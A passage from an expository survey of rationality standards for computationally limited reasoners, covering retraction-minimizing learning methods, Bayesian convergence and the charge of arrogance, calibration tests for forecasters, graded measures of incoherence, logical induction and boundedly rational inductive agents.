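Nielsen and Wofsey answered that it does. Their example is a rule that matches the straight rule except that it estimates 50% heads after two tails. After one tail, it estimates 0% heads. Its next estimate will be 50% whether the coin lands heads or tails, since the straight rule also estimates 50% after a tail and a head. Changing the estimate after one tail from 0% to 50% therefore never slows the rule down, and it speeds the rule up if the coin keeps alternating between tails and heads. So the original rule is not speed-optimal.

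The general theorem is that a finite set of estimates can belong to a speed-optimal rule exactly when it is *dynamically coherent*, meaning that each estimate lies within the range of the estimates that might come next. For example, an estimate of 50% now is incoherent if the estimate after the next toss will be at least 60% however the coin lands.

The theorem refutes the claim that a long-run standard can never constrain the short run. But the constraint is weak, because it requires only that estimates fit together, whether or not they fit the evidence. A rule that estimates 99% heads for the first $10^{100}$ tosses, however they land, is dynamically coherent, since its estimate doesn't move. The theorem implies that some speed-optimal rule does exactly this, so speed-optimality also allows a rule to start learning late. No other rule is faster, because this one is right from the start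 if the true limit happens to be 99%.

### Counting changes of mind

Salmon concluded that Reichenbach's approach needed separate norms of inductive rationality. In *Means-Ends Epistemology*, Schulte (2001) proposes adding further goals instead. This is the approach of *formal learning theory*, which Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold began in the 1960s and which Kevin Kelly, Schulte and others developed as a theory of scientific method. In this theory, a method is *reliable* if it eventually settles on the right answer whatever the evidence turns out to be. A reliable method can behave in any way in the short run, so learning theorists also consider how quickly a method settles and how often it retracts an answer.

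In Schulte's main example, physicists want to know whether a certain particle exists. They run one experiment after another and assume that if the particle exists, one of them will eventually detect it. Five methods they might use compare as follows.

| Method | Reliable? | Most retractions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer "no" until a detection | Yes | 1 |
| Answer "yes" for 100 failed experiments, then "no" until a detection | Yes | 2 |
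| Give no answer for 100 failed experiments, then "no" until a detection | Yes | 1 |
| Answer "yes" for ever | No | 0 |
| Give no answer until a detection | No | 0 |

The second method retracts its answer after 100 failures, and must retract again if the 150th experiment detects the particle. Any method that starts with "yes" runs this risk, because to be reliable it must eventually abandon that answer if the experiments keep failing, and the particle may turn up afterwards. The third method makes no unnecessary retractions, but it is never faster than the first and is slower if there is no particle. Schulte proves that only the first method is reliable, minimizes the maximum number of retractions, and is not needlessly slow.

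This result is much stronger than the one about speed. A method that answers "yes" for $10^{100}$ failed experiments is reliable, but the limit on retractions excludes it from the first day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes this as a reversal of the old objection, because for some problems limiting retractions leaves only one permissible answer at each stage.

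Schulte argues that trying to avoid retractions one at a time is self-defeating. A physicist who has said that a particle exists can always reason that waiting for one more experiment might avoid a retraction and can't cause an extra one. The same reasoning applies after every failed experiment, so the physicist would never retract the claim, even if there is no particle. Schulte therefore compares methods by their worst-case number of retractions over the whole inquiry.

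The goal also gives no guidance for choosing between reliable methods when there is no limit on the retractions that any of them might need. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. The observed swans could be white until a reliable method outputs "white", then black until it outputs "black", and this could repeat any finite number of times before the colour stops changing. Every reliable method therefore has the same unlimited worst case. Where the goal does give guidance, that guidance depends on which possibilities the inquirer takes seriously at the outset.

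In mathematics, this goal conflicts with logical induction. The question "Does this sentence have a proof?" has the same structure as the question about the particle, since a proof may turn up at any time and settles the matter when it does. The favoured method is therefore to answer "no" until someone finds a proof. This closely resembles pricing every sentence at zero until a proof appears, which the logical induction criterion excludes because a reasoner who does this fails to learn from earlier theorems on a list. The two standards differ partly because a method in Schulte's theory must give an answer or abstain, while a price can express 90% confidence. But a reasoner who anticipates proofs must also sometimes be wrong and change its mind, so a standard that minimises changes of mind on each sentence discourages the anticipation that logical induction was designed to provide.

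### Bayesian convergence and the charge of arrogance

Bayesians have long used theorems about the long run to answer the worry that people may start from any coherent probabilities they like. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people agree about which events have probability zero, each must be certain that their forecasts will converge as they see the same evidence. In 1982, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a similar theorem for sentences in a language that includes arithmetic. If the evidence eventually distinguishes between any two possible worlds, a reasoner is certain that its probability for any given sentence will approach 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. These reasoners already give every truth of arithmetic probability 1, so the theorem is about learning facts about the world, not mathematics.

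John Earman complained in 1992 that such theorems give no indication of how long convergence takes. Suppose, for example, that someone thinks a coin is almost certainly fair, but gives probability $10^{-30}$ to its having two heads. Each toss that lands heads doubles the odds in favour of two heads. After 50 heads in a row, the probability is still only about one in a quadrillion. After 100 it is 56%, and after 110 it is 99.9%. Someone who starts from $10^{-300}$ needs almost a thousand heads to reach 50%. Both people converge, but no number of heads is enough for everyone, because the starting probability can be any positive number.

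In the terms used for logical inductors, this guarantee is pointwise, not uniform. The Bayesian has one advantage, because anyone who knows the starting probability in this example can calculate the delay, whereas no logical inductor has a computable bound on how long it takes to learn theorems.

In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" means pride), Belot (2013) argues instead that the convergence theorems are an embarrassment to Bayesians, because they require a rational person to be certain of success even at tasks where failure is typical.

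Suppose someone sees an endless series of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and wants to know whether it eventually becomes all 0s. No finite number of digits can settle this. Belot calls a reasoner open-minded if, whatever digits they have seen, some continuation would raise their probability for "yes" to at least 50% and another would lower it below 50%. An adversary can then choose digits that keep moving the probability back and forth across 50%, so that it never converges to 0 or 1. Yet by a theorem Paul Lévy proved in 1937, a Bayesian assigns probability zero to meeting such a series.

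Belot's sense of "typical" comes from topology and can be explained with a game. Two players build a series by taking turns adding a block of digits of any finite length. A set of series is typical if the second player can always make the finished series belong to it. The second player can force the reasoner to fail by including in each block some digits that raise the probability and some that lower it. Failure is therefore typical, even though the reasoner is certain that it won't happen.

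Brian Skyrms had already given one reply in 1984, quoted in Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability*. He argued that it makes no sense to ask a Bayesian why they believe the real series isn't in a set of probability zero, since the probability is their degree of belief. This shows that the Bayesian is consistent, but it doesn't rule out arrogance.

A better reply is that typicality in this sense may have no bearing on how confident anyone should be. As Zaffora Blando notes, the series in which the proportion of 1s approaches one half are atypical by the same definition. The second player in the game can always add enough 1s to push the proportion above 99%, and later enough 0s to push it below 1%. Someone who tosses a fair coin and is certain that the proportion of heads will approach one half is therefore certain of something atypical, but nobody would call that arrogant. Belot's argument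 needs a reason to trust topology over probability in the case he discusses but not in the case of the coin.

Other philosophers have preferred to change Bayesianism, some by dropping countable additivity, the axiom that extends the addition rule to infinitely many alternatives, and others by allowing imprecise probabilities. Zaffora Blando keeps the standard theory and asks how far the problem extends. For several natural classes of questions, roughly those whose answers vary almost continuously with the data, success is typical in Belot's sense too. But every sufficiently complex class contains questions on which failure is typical.

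Belot doesn't discuss markets, but the adversary's series lets a trader exploit an open-minded Bayesian, though not a logical inductor. Such a Bayesian is never certain of either answer, but is certain that their probability will eventually approach 0 or 1. So after any finite number of digits, some continuation must take the probability above 90% and another must take it below 10%. If the Bayesian's probabilities are computable, a program can find these continuations and produce a series on which the probability keeps rising above 90% and falling below 10%. If a deductive process releases this series, a trader can exploit the Bayesian by repeatedly buying below 10 cents and selling above 90.

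LIA's price for the same claim would settle on every series that a program can produce, without even a probability-zero set of exceptions. The digits never prove or refute the claim, so by non-dogmatism the final price would lie strictly between zero and a dollar rather than at the true value. LIA therefore avoids the Bayesian's swings, but it lacks the Bayesian's certainty that it will find the answer.

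### Can an ignorant forecaster pass?

Statisticians had a version of the same dispute about weather forecasts. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, in the long run, it rains on 80% of the days for which they forecast an 80% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that coherent forecasters who see each day's weather must be certain that they will be calibrated. Dawid was uneasy about this result, and Belot describes the charge of arrogance as related to Dawid's objection but sharper.

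Calibration is easy to achieve without being useful. Suppose it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Forecasters can even improve their calibration by making worse forecasts. If it rained on only 5 of the first 10 days for which they said 80%, they can say 80% on the next 15 days when they are certain of rain. It will then have rained on 20 of those 25 days, which is exactly 80%.

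An obvious repair is to check calibration on selected days. The forecaster who always says 50% is badly wrong on the even-numbered days, because it rains on all of them or none. Dawid later required calibration on every set of days that a computable rule can pick out in advance. The logical induction criterion excludes the same forecaster similarly, because a trader that buys a share in rain at 50 cents before each wet day makes 50 cents every time.

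No finite record can refute a claim about long-run calibration. As Fleig-Goldstein (2026) explains in *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, new data can make a forecaster appear calibrated to any degree for any length of time, and can then keep changing that appearance indefinitely. A tester therefore has to choose a finite number of days and a rule for passing or failing the forecaster at the end. The question is then whether someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass.

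A forecaster who uses a fixed rule can't be sure of being calibrated, because it might rain on exactly those days when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast below 50% is then more than 50 points too low, and every other forecast is at least 50 points too high. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can avoid this by choosing forecasts partly at random. With a suitable method, the forecaster is almost certain to be calibrated in the long run whatever the weather does, even if it depends on past forecasts, as long as it doesn't depend on today's random choice. Logical induction handles the similar sentence "my price is below 50 cents" without randomness, by requiring traders to respond continuously to prices.

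Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem isn't peculiar to calibration. Take any test that lasts a fixed number of days and that a true expert, who knows the real probabilities, passes at least 95% of the time. The argument that an ignorant forecaster can pass it equally often goes roughly as follows:

1. Imagine a game in which nature chooses the probabilities of all possible weather and the forecaster chooses forecasts. The forecaster wins by passing the test.
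2. If nature had to reveal its choice first, the forecaster could announce nature's own probabilities and win at least 95% of the time, because the test passes true experts.
3. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, moving second gives no advantage in such a game when players can choose at random.
4. So there is one random method of forecasting that wins at least 95% of the time whatever nature does.

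To find this method, the forecaster needs to know how the test works but nothing about the weather. LIA's search for prices similarly depends on the traders' strategies and not on which sentences are true, but it uses a fixed-point theorem instead of the minimax theorem.

Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra added computational limits in 2009. They described a test that runs quickly but that ignorant forecasters can pass only if they can solve computationally difficult problems. For example, suppose the pattern of wet and dry days in the first month encodes the product of two large primes, and the pattern in the second month encodes the primes themselves. The test can check the second month against the first by multiplying. An expert who knows what the weather will be forecasts the second month perfectly, while someone without that knowledge would have to factor the number in time.

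Whether these results are good or bad news depends on what a test is for. A test of *expertise* should pass forecasters who know about the weather and fail those who don't. Sandroni's theorem is therefore bad news for anyone who wants to hire an expert based on such a test. Fortnow and Vohra's result is encouraging because it suggests that impostors with limited computing power can sometimes be caught.

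A norm of *rationality* should be one that ignorant people can meet, since ignorance isn't irrational. For such a norm, one wants to prove that some forecasting method can pass without any knowledge of the weather. The theorem that LIA meets the logical induction criterion is a result of this kind, and it is no objection that LIA passes without knowing which unproved sentences are true. But passing isn't a sign of expertise either, because a reasoner can meet the criterion and still have nothing useful to offer on a conjecture that someone needs to assign a probability to today.

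A standard for limited reasoners should excuse failures that come only from a lack of computing power. In the factoring example, the second month's weather follows from the first month's, and the forecaster lacks only the computing power to work it out, so its failure is a case of logical ignorance. The logical induction criterion excuses this failure when factoring is too hard for the traders as well. But LIA avoids exploitation by the traders only by doing far more computation than any of them, and a reasoner with no more computing power than its opponents may be unable to meet the criterion.

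## Measuring exploitability at a single moment

The probabilities that someone holds today cannot violate the logical induction criterion. They can violate de Finetti's norm, but it only classifies them as coherent or incoherent, and no reasoner with limited time is coherent about everything. A compromise is to measure how exploitable a reasoner's current probabilities are. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, motivate this with the example of rounding. Rounding coherent probabilities to either ten or two decimal places can make them incoherent, but rounding to two seems worse.

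### Sure losses relative to the size of the bets

The amount of money a bookie can extract is not a useful measure by itself, because doubling every bet doubles it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, therefore divide the sure loss by the amount invested in the bets. Let $p_i$ be the reasoner's price for claim $A_i$, and let $\alpha_i$ be the number of shares in it that the bookie sells to the reasoner (negative if the bookie buys). The degree of incoherence is

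$$\max_{\alpha}\ \frac{\min_{w}\ \sum_i \alpha_i\,\big(p_i-w(A_i)\big)}{e(\alpha)},$$

where $w(A_i)$ is 1 if the claim is true in the world $w$ and 0 if it is false, and $e(\alpha)$ is the amount invested. If no bets guarantee a loss, the degree is zero.

If a reasoner gives probability 0.6 to both a claim and its negation, a bookie can sell the reasoner one share in each for a total of $1.20. Exactly one share pays a dollar, so the reasoner loses 20 cents. The degree of incoherence depends on what counts as the investment.

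| Normalization | Amount invested | Degree of incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate of loss | The most the reasoner could lose on each bet, added up: \$1.20 | 1/6 |
| Rate of profit | The most the bookie could lose on each bet, added up: \$0.80 | 1/4 |
| Neutral, by total | The payouts of all the shares, added up: \$2 | 1/10 |
| Neutral, by largest bet | The payout of the largest bet: \$1 | 1/5 |

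The choice can affect comparisons between reasoners. In *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (1999), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane consider prices of 60, 70 and 20 cents for three claims of which exactly one is true. If a bookie sells the reasoner one share of each, the reasoner pays $1.50 and gets back one dollar, a rate of loss of 1/3. The bookie gets the highest rate of profit by leaving out the third claim, which makes at least 30 cents while risking 70, a rate of 3/7. If the three prices were 50 cents each, both rates would be 1/3. So the two sets of prices are equally incoherent by the rate of loss, but the first is worse by the rate of profit.

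Adding up the investments also means that only the worst bets count. Someone who prices a thousand unrelated claims and their negations at 60 cents each has the same rate of loss as someone who does this for one claim, since both the losses and the investment are a thousand times larger. Dividing by the largest bet instead gives 200 for the thousand claims and 0.2 for the single claim. This better reflects the number of mistakes, but people with more opinions will tend to score worse just because they have more of them.

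With any of these normalizations, we can measure exploitability on a single day. The late starter, which copies LIA only after day $10^{100}$, prices "1+1=2" at zero on day 1. A bookie can take a share for free and be sure of a dollar, which is the most the late starter could lose on that bet. Its rate of loss on day 1 is therefore 100%.

### Reasoning from an incoherent position

A graded measure can also help someone who is already incoherent and has to price something new. Suppose a reasoner prices the victory of Ann, Bob and Cat in an election at 40, 20 and 30 cents, although one of them must win. The reasoner then has to price a bet that pays a dollar if Cat wins, pays nothing if Ann wins, and returns the price if Bob wins. By a theorem of Schervish and colleagues, any price from 37.5 to 50 cents leaves the bookie's best rate of profit unchanged, and any other price raises it. The usual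 formula for conditional probability gives 30/70, or about 43 cents, which is within this range. Schervish and colleagues show that in such cases the formula always gives a price that doesn't raise the bookie's rate, so following it makes sense even for incoherent reasoners.

Seidenfeld and colleagues apply the idea to mathematics to answer a challenge that Savage raised in 1967. He observed that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with probability theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Suppose a reasoner knows that π begins 3.14159 but not the next digit. A random point in a circle has probability $2/\pi$ of landing in the largest square that fits inside the circle. The reasoner can draw random points, count how many land in the square, and use Bayes' theorem to update its probabilities for the hit rate.

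These probabilities are incoherent from the start, because the hit rate is a mathematical constant and the reasoner spreads its confidence over many values. But they almost surely concentrate around $2/\pi$, and the degree of incoherence tends to zero. In one illustration with $10^{16}$ points, the reasoner correctly becomes more than 99.9% sure that the sixth decimal of $\pi$ is 2.

*Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) points out that a Bayesian update can make an incoherent reasoner more incoherent, depending on the data. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads a quarter of the time, and a reasoner gives each possibility probability 0.6, for a total of 1.2 instead of 1. The reasoner also gives heads 0.4 and tails 0.6 on the next toss. If the coin lands heads, Bayes' theorem gives 0.75 for the fair coin and 0.375 for the biased one, so the total falls to 1.125 and the reasoner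 becomes more coherent. If it lands tails, the probabilities become 0.5 and 0.75, and the total rises to 1.25. The paper concludes that comparing incoherent people by their degree of coherence makes their rationality depend too much on luck.

### Is it better to be nearly coherent?

In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017), Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel show that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. They use this to argue that getting closer to coherence can be valuable even without reaching it.

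One can measure a probability's inaccuracy by squaring its distance from the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The coherent probabilities closest to 0.6 and 0.6 are 0.5 and 0.5. The table shows steps from the first pair to the second and, for comparison, a reasoner with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2.

| Probabilities of the claim and its negation | Inaccuracy if the claim is true | Inaccuracy if it is false | Sure loss on one share of each |
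| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 20 cents |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 10 cents |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 10 cents |

Someone who moves halfway, to 0.55 and 0.55, becomes more accurate whatever the truth is. The same holds for every step along the straight line to the nearest coherent probabilities. In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek credits Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* with a result that covers both greater accuracy and smaller sure losses. But Konek thinks Staffel's strategy for explaining why less incoherence is better needs a small change.

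The result concerns a particular way of reducing incoherence. Moving from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.2 also halves the sure loss, but it makes the reasoner far less accurate if the claim is false. The less incoherent of two people is therefore not necessarily better off, but they are forgoing a smaller guaranteed improvement in accuracy. With squared distances, the degree of incoherence equals the largest improvement that a change of probabilities could guarantee, which is 0.02 for 0.6 and 0.6 and 0.005 for 0.9 and 0.2. It seems plausible that forgoing a larger guaranteed improvement is worse, but the mathematics doesn't prove it.

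### Scores that nobody can compute

In these examples it is obvious which claims conflict, but the neutral measure doesn't depend on how hard an inconsistency is to find. For a single claim that is logically true or false, it is the distance between the claim's price and its truth value. A price of 50 cents therefore scores 0.5 whether the claim is "1+1=2" or a theorem whose shortest proof would fill a library.

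There is also no general way to compute the degree of incoherence. A sentence of arithmetic priced at a dollar has a degree of incoherence of 1 if the axioms refute it and 0 if they don't. A program that computed the degree would therefore decide which sentences are refutable, and no program can do that. Checking for coherence is NP-complete even when only "and", "or" and "not" connect the claims.

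The measure also gives absurd results if one applies it to all the sentences of arithmetic at once. No program can price every theorem above 50 cents and every refutable sentence below 50 cents, because its prices would then separate the provable from the refutable, which the argument about deadlines for learning showed is impossible. So on any day, every computable reasoner misprices some provable or refutable sentence by at least 50 cents, and has a neutral score (by total) of at least 0.5. A reasoner that does no thinking and prices every sentence at 50 cents gets the best possible score, exactly 0.5, because no bet at that price can lose more than half its payout. LIA scores 1, the worst possible, because on any day it prices all but finitely many sentences at zero, including some theorems.

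Restricting the measure to a finite list of claims avoids this result, but another problem remains. Consider many claims that some distant digit of π is a 7, and suppose one in ten is true. A reasoner that can't calculate the digits should price each claim at 10 cents. Its average distance from the truth is then

$$0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18.$$

If it priced them all at zero, the average would be only 0.1. So the neutral measure gives a better average score for being certain, without any proof, that every claim is false.

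Squared distances avoid this. The average is 0.09 for a price of 10 cents and 0.1 for a price of zero, so the sensible price scores better. But when every claim is logically true or false, the only coherent probabilities are the truth values, so the distance to coherence equals the distance to the truth. Grading mathematical beliefs this way therefore measures how wrong they are, and a good reasoner with little computing time may be very wrong.

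### Counting only the possibilities a person recognizes

Hacking's 1967 proposal removes the penalty for hidden inconsistencies. A Dutch book must lose the reasoner money in every possible world. "Possible" usually means logically possible, but Hacking counts a world as possible for a person if that person has not yet ruled it out. This fits Eells's complaint that no scientist's beliefs respond to all the logical facts.

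Suppose someone gives probability 0.6 to each of two mathematical claims. Each claim is equivalent to the negation of the other, but only a long proof shows it. Before finding the proof, the person recognizes four possibilities, including one in which both claims are true and one in which both are false. No pair of bets at these prices loses in all four, so the degree of incoherence is zero. After finding the proof, the person recognizes only two possibilities, and the rate of loss rises to 1/6 even though the probabilities haven't changed.

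Richard Pettigrew has developed this into a fuller theory of logical ignorance, based on the idea that being rational means doing as well as one can from one's own point of view. Pettigrew's example is a first-year logic student who has to check the formula $((p\to q)\to p)\to p$ with a truth table. The formula is a logical truth, but the student isn't irrational to be unsure of it before starting, or to become more confident with each of the four rows. Learning a logical fact removes possibilities, just as learning an ordinary fact does.

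Pettigrew shows how the demands on a person's probabilities grow with what they know, using three sentences $A$, $B$ and $C$, where $C$ is "$A$ or $B$". Someone who hasn't noticed this recognizes eight combinations of truth values and may give the sentences any probabilities. Once they notice, four combinations remain, and $C$ must be at least as probable as $A$ and as $B$, and no more probable than the sum of the two. If they then learn that $A$ and $B$ can't both be true, the probability of $C$ must equal that sum.

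Pettigrew argues that a standard like this can still require something of each person, even though for any claim there could be someone who hasn't ruled out its being false. Anyone who has completed the truth table for a tautology must be certain of it, but could fail to be, because ruling out a possibility and setting one's confidence are separate processes. Seidenfeld and colleagues ask what remains of the old distinction between coherent and incoherent probabilities if each person determines which possibilities count. Some of it remains, because a person can't remove a Dutch book just by declaring that they recognize more possibilities than they do. But a bookie needs to know what someone has ruled out before deciding whether their prices are incoherent.

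The standard also seems to favour people who never think, because they have ruled out so little. Pettigrew deals with this by asking when ignorance is itself a fault, using I. J. Good's 1967 theorem on the value of information. Suppose someone is 50% sure of a claim and will win 100 dollars for saying correctly whether it is true. They can expect 50 dollars from guessing and 100 from working out the answer first. If working it out would take less than 50 dollars' worth of effort, they should do it. For an ideal reasoner with no limits on computing or storage, Pettigrew keeps the demand for logical omniscience.

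Hacking's possibilities closely resemble the plausible worlds of logical induction, where a deductive process rules worlds out. Combining that version with the graded measure gives a score that a program can compute for any finite list of claims, though perhaps slowly. The score shows that the late starter is exploitable as soon as the deductive process outputs "1+1=2". But it shows no problem with the reasoner that each day picks an arbitrary plausible world and is certain of everything true in it. That reasoner is perfectly coherent by Hacking's standard, though it may be badly wrong about every open question.

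Garrabrant and colleagues identify this gap in proposals that enforce a logical relationship only once someone has proved it. A trader can profit from an unproved pattern, but it has to bet repeatedly and wait for the results, so a single day's prices can't show whether a reasoner is learning such patterns.

### Should limited reasoners aim for coherence?

Grading people by their distance from coherence assumes that coherence is the right target. *Accuracy and Coherence*, a recent paper on bounded rationality, questions this assumption. It argues that, past a certain point, changing how we reason to make our judgements more accurate often makes them less coherent. It concludes that coherence is at most one goal to weigh against others.

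The earlier numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a quick method judges each claim separately and usually gives 0.9 to true claims and 0.2 to their negations. Its inaccuracy on such a pair is 0.05. Someone who gives every claim and its negation 0.5 is coherent but has an inaccuracy of 0.5. De Bona and Staffel's result still applies, because moving to 0.85 and 0.15 would make the method coherent and reduce its inaccuracy whether or not the claim is true, but only by 0.005. The time needed to find and repair such conflicts among millions of beliefs might be better spent on something else.

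Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, thinks we should pay at least as much attention to how people reason as to the beliefs they end up with. For example, a theory that only evaluates beliefs gives us no natural way to determine how long someone may take to respond to new evidence. That depends on how they should think about the evidence and how long such thinking takes. The best available way of reasoning may also produce incoherent beliefs, when the only ways to avoid the incoherence would waste effort.

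Thorstad also distinguishes two kinds of ideal. Robert Pasnau begins with the most perfect state that beings like us could reach and asks how much of it we can demand in ordinary life. Thorstad prefers to begin with a standard that directly judges a belief or a way of reasoning, such as "use the most reliable method you have". No computable reasoner can be fully coherent about arithmetic, so full coherence is not an ideal of Pasnau's kind for such reasoners, and its defenders need it to be a standard of Thorstad's kind. They could ask people to be as coherent as their limits allow, but would then have to explain why coherence should come before accuracy.

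Any such theory has to decide which limits excuse a reasoner. Slow processing and a small memory seem to excuse mistakes, while unreliable rules of thumb and overconfidence don't, but Jennifer Carr objects that there is no principled way to draw this line. Thorstad proposes that only the limits of a reasoner's *cognitive architecture* count, meaning the underlying machinery that stays the same across tasks. Working memory capacity is part of that machinery, but an unreliable rule of thumb isn't, because the same mind could have used a better one.

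Thorstad's proposal would change which reasoners are at fault. The logical induction criterion limits the traders' computing power but not the reasoner's, whereas Thorstad would start from what the reasoner can do. A small machine that could never run LIA would then not be irrational for failing the criterion. The late starter could not be excused on these grounds, because a machine that can run LIA after day $10^{100}$ could have run it from day 1.

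## Standards for reasoners that must act

Most limited reasoners form beliefs to decide what to do. The logical induction criterion applies only to the beliefs, so a reasoner can meet it while neglecting the questions its decisions depend on. For example, someone choosing between two routes wants to know which is shorter. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that LIA has no way to direct its computation towards such a question, so it doesn't meet their requirement of decision rationality. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a task.

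A logical inductor can still inform some decisions. In Levine's example, an agent has to deal with another program and can't yet prove whether that program will cooperate. The inductor's price for "the program will cooperate" gives the agent a probability to use while the search for a proof continues.

Prices are less reliable guides to the agent's own options. Suppose an agent can take either 5 or 10 dollars each day, and early prices imply that taking the 10 would bring it nothing, so it takes the 5. Nobody finds out what taking the 10 would have brought, so no trader profits by correcting the mistake, and the agent may go on taking the 5 forever. It could discover the mistake by sometimes choosing at random, but Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, don't think a standard of rationality should require randomness. They propose a criterion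 that applies directly to choices.

### Hypotheses that promise rewards

In their theory, an agent faces a new list of options each day, picks one and receives a reward between 0 and 1 dollar. It never learns what the other options would have paid. It tries to earn as much as it can each day, whatever the effect on later days. With each choice, it also announces an estimate of the reward.

A *hypothesis* is a rival method that also recommends an option each day and predicts a reward, called its promise. It *outpromises* the agent on a day when its promise is higher than the agent's estimate. The agent can test a hypothesis only by choosing the option it recommends.

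Let $r_t$ be the reward on day $t$, $a_t$ the agent's estimate, $h_t$ a hypothesis's promise and $M$ the set of days on which the agent tests that hypothesis. A *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, meets two conditions:

1. It doesn't overestimate in the long run. For every $\varepsilon>0$, the average of $a_t-r_t$ over the first $T$ days is below $\varepsilon$ once $T$ is large enough.
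2. It *covers* every efficiently computable hypothesis. Either the hypothesis outpromises the agent on only finitely many days, or its record on the tests,

$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(r_t-h_t),$$

tends to minus infinity as $T$ runs through the days on which it outpromises the agent.

If a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent must test it infinitely often, and may keep rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of its predictions by a growing total. If the predictions are accurate, the agent must eventually raise its estimates to match them. Because it can't overestimate its rewards on average, it must then earn that much too.

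For example, suppose the agent can bet each day on a remote binary digit of π, winning a dollar if the digit is 1, or take a sure payment that alternates between 30 and 60 cents. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Because that promise always holds, the agent's estimates are at least as high as the payment from some day on. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 49 cents. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis earn about 50 cents on average, so its estimates must eventually be at least 49 cents. The same argument applies to 49.9 cents and any other promise below 50 cents. The agent therefore has to earn at least 55 cents a day on average in the long run, which means betting on the 30-cent days and taking the sure payment on the 60-cent days, except on a share of days that shrinks to zero.

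Oesterheld and colleagues prove this more generally. If an option's payoffs look random to every method as fast as the agent, and their expected values are easy to compute, a BRIA earns at least the average of those values in the long run. If it can efficiently identify an option that guarantees an efficiently computable payoff, it also earns at least that much in the long run. So if a BRIA can always decline to bet, nobody can keep taking money from it.

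The promises are essential to these results. Suppose an agent instead compared the average rewards of two rules, one that always takes the highest payment on offer and one that takes the lowest payment above 50 cents if there is one. If the agent tested the first rule only on days when every payment was below 50 cents, that rule would look worse even though it is better. A rule that makes promises can promise less on poor days, so the agent can judge it by whether it earns what it promised.

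The theory also handles options whose payoffs depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. Suppose one option pays 50 cents, and the other pays a dollar if the agent's program takes the 50 cents and nothing otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it was going to take and would prefer the other one, which is a contradiction. A BRIA learns to take the 50 cents, because the other option never pays when the agent chooses it.

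Many theories of learning ask an agent to minimise *regret*, which is how much more some fixed alternative would have earned given the payoffs actually on offer. This can reduce an agent's earnings when payoffs depend on predictions of its choice. In one example, both options pay 25 cents if the agent is certain to choose the second. If it is certain to choose the first, the first pays 75 cents and the second pays a dollar. Always choosing the first earns 75 cents a day with a regret of 25 cents, while always choosing the second has no regret but earns only 25 cents a day, so minimising regret would mean giving up two-thirds of the money.

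### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues show that BRIAs exist by constructing one that runs a daily auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis has an account of imaginary money and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the day's reward. Hypotheses that promise more reward than they deliver run out of money, so in the long run the agent follows the highest bidder among the rest.

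This takes much less computation than LIA. If every hypothesis runs within a certain time limit, the agent needs only that limit multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld suggests in an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan that LIA is slower because it has to search for a list of prices, while the auction only has to find the largest bid. The agent still can't be quite as fast as its hypotheses. If it were, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend something else and promise a dollar, and the agent would never test that hypothesis.

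Each hypothesis also needs a small daily allowance, so that a good one can recover from bad luck. The allowances for any one hypothesis must add up to infinity, or the agent might stop testing it. But the average daily total across all hypotheses must tend to zero, because that average limits how much the agent overestimates. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest giving the $i$th hypothesis $1/(n\,i^2)$ dollars on day $n$. Replacing $n$ with $\sqrt n$ also works.

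The choice matters a lot in finite time. Suppose the first hypothesis recommends an option that pays 50 cents and the tenth recommends one that pays 60. The tenth must accumulate 50 cents from its allowance before it can outbid the first.

| Allowance on day $n$ | Days until the tenth hypothesis has 50 cents | Most the agent can overestimate by, on average, over 1,000 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1/(n\,i^2)$ | about $3\times10^{21}$ | 1.2 cents |
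| $1/(\sqrt n\,i^2)$ | about 660 | 10 cents |

A larger allowance lets the agent find the better option sooner, but it also leads to more tests of bad hypotheses. Agents with larger and smaller allowances both meet the criterion, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

### What a BRIA may do

Like the logical induction criterion, this criterion doesn't guarantee good behavior over any finite period. Suppose an agent chooses every day between a box containing a dollar and an empty one. It can take the empty box for the first $10^{100}$ days, then behave like a BRIA, and still meet the criterion. Its average overestimate still tends to zero or below, and ignoring any finite number of tests doesn't stop a record from tending to minus infinity. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that their agents need not behave well "out-of-the-box". They think no theory could specify how best to use ten hours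 of computing on an arbitrary problem, or at what odds to bet on an unproved conjecture.

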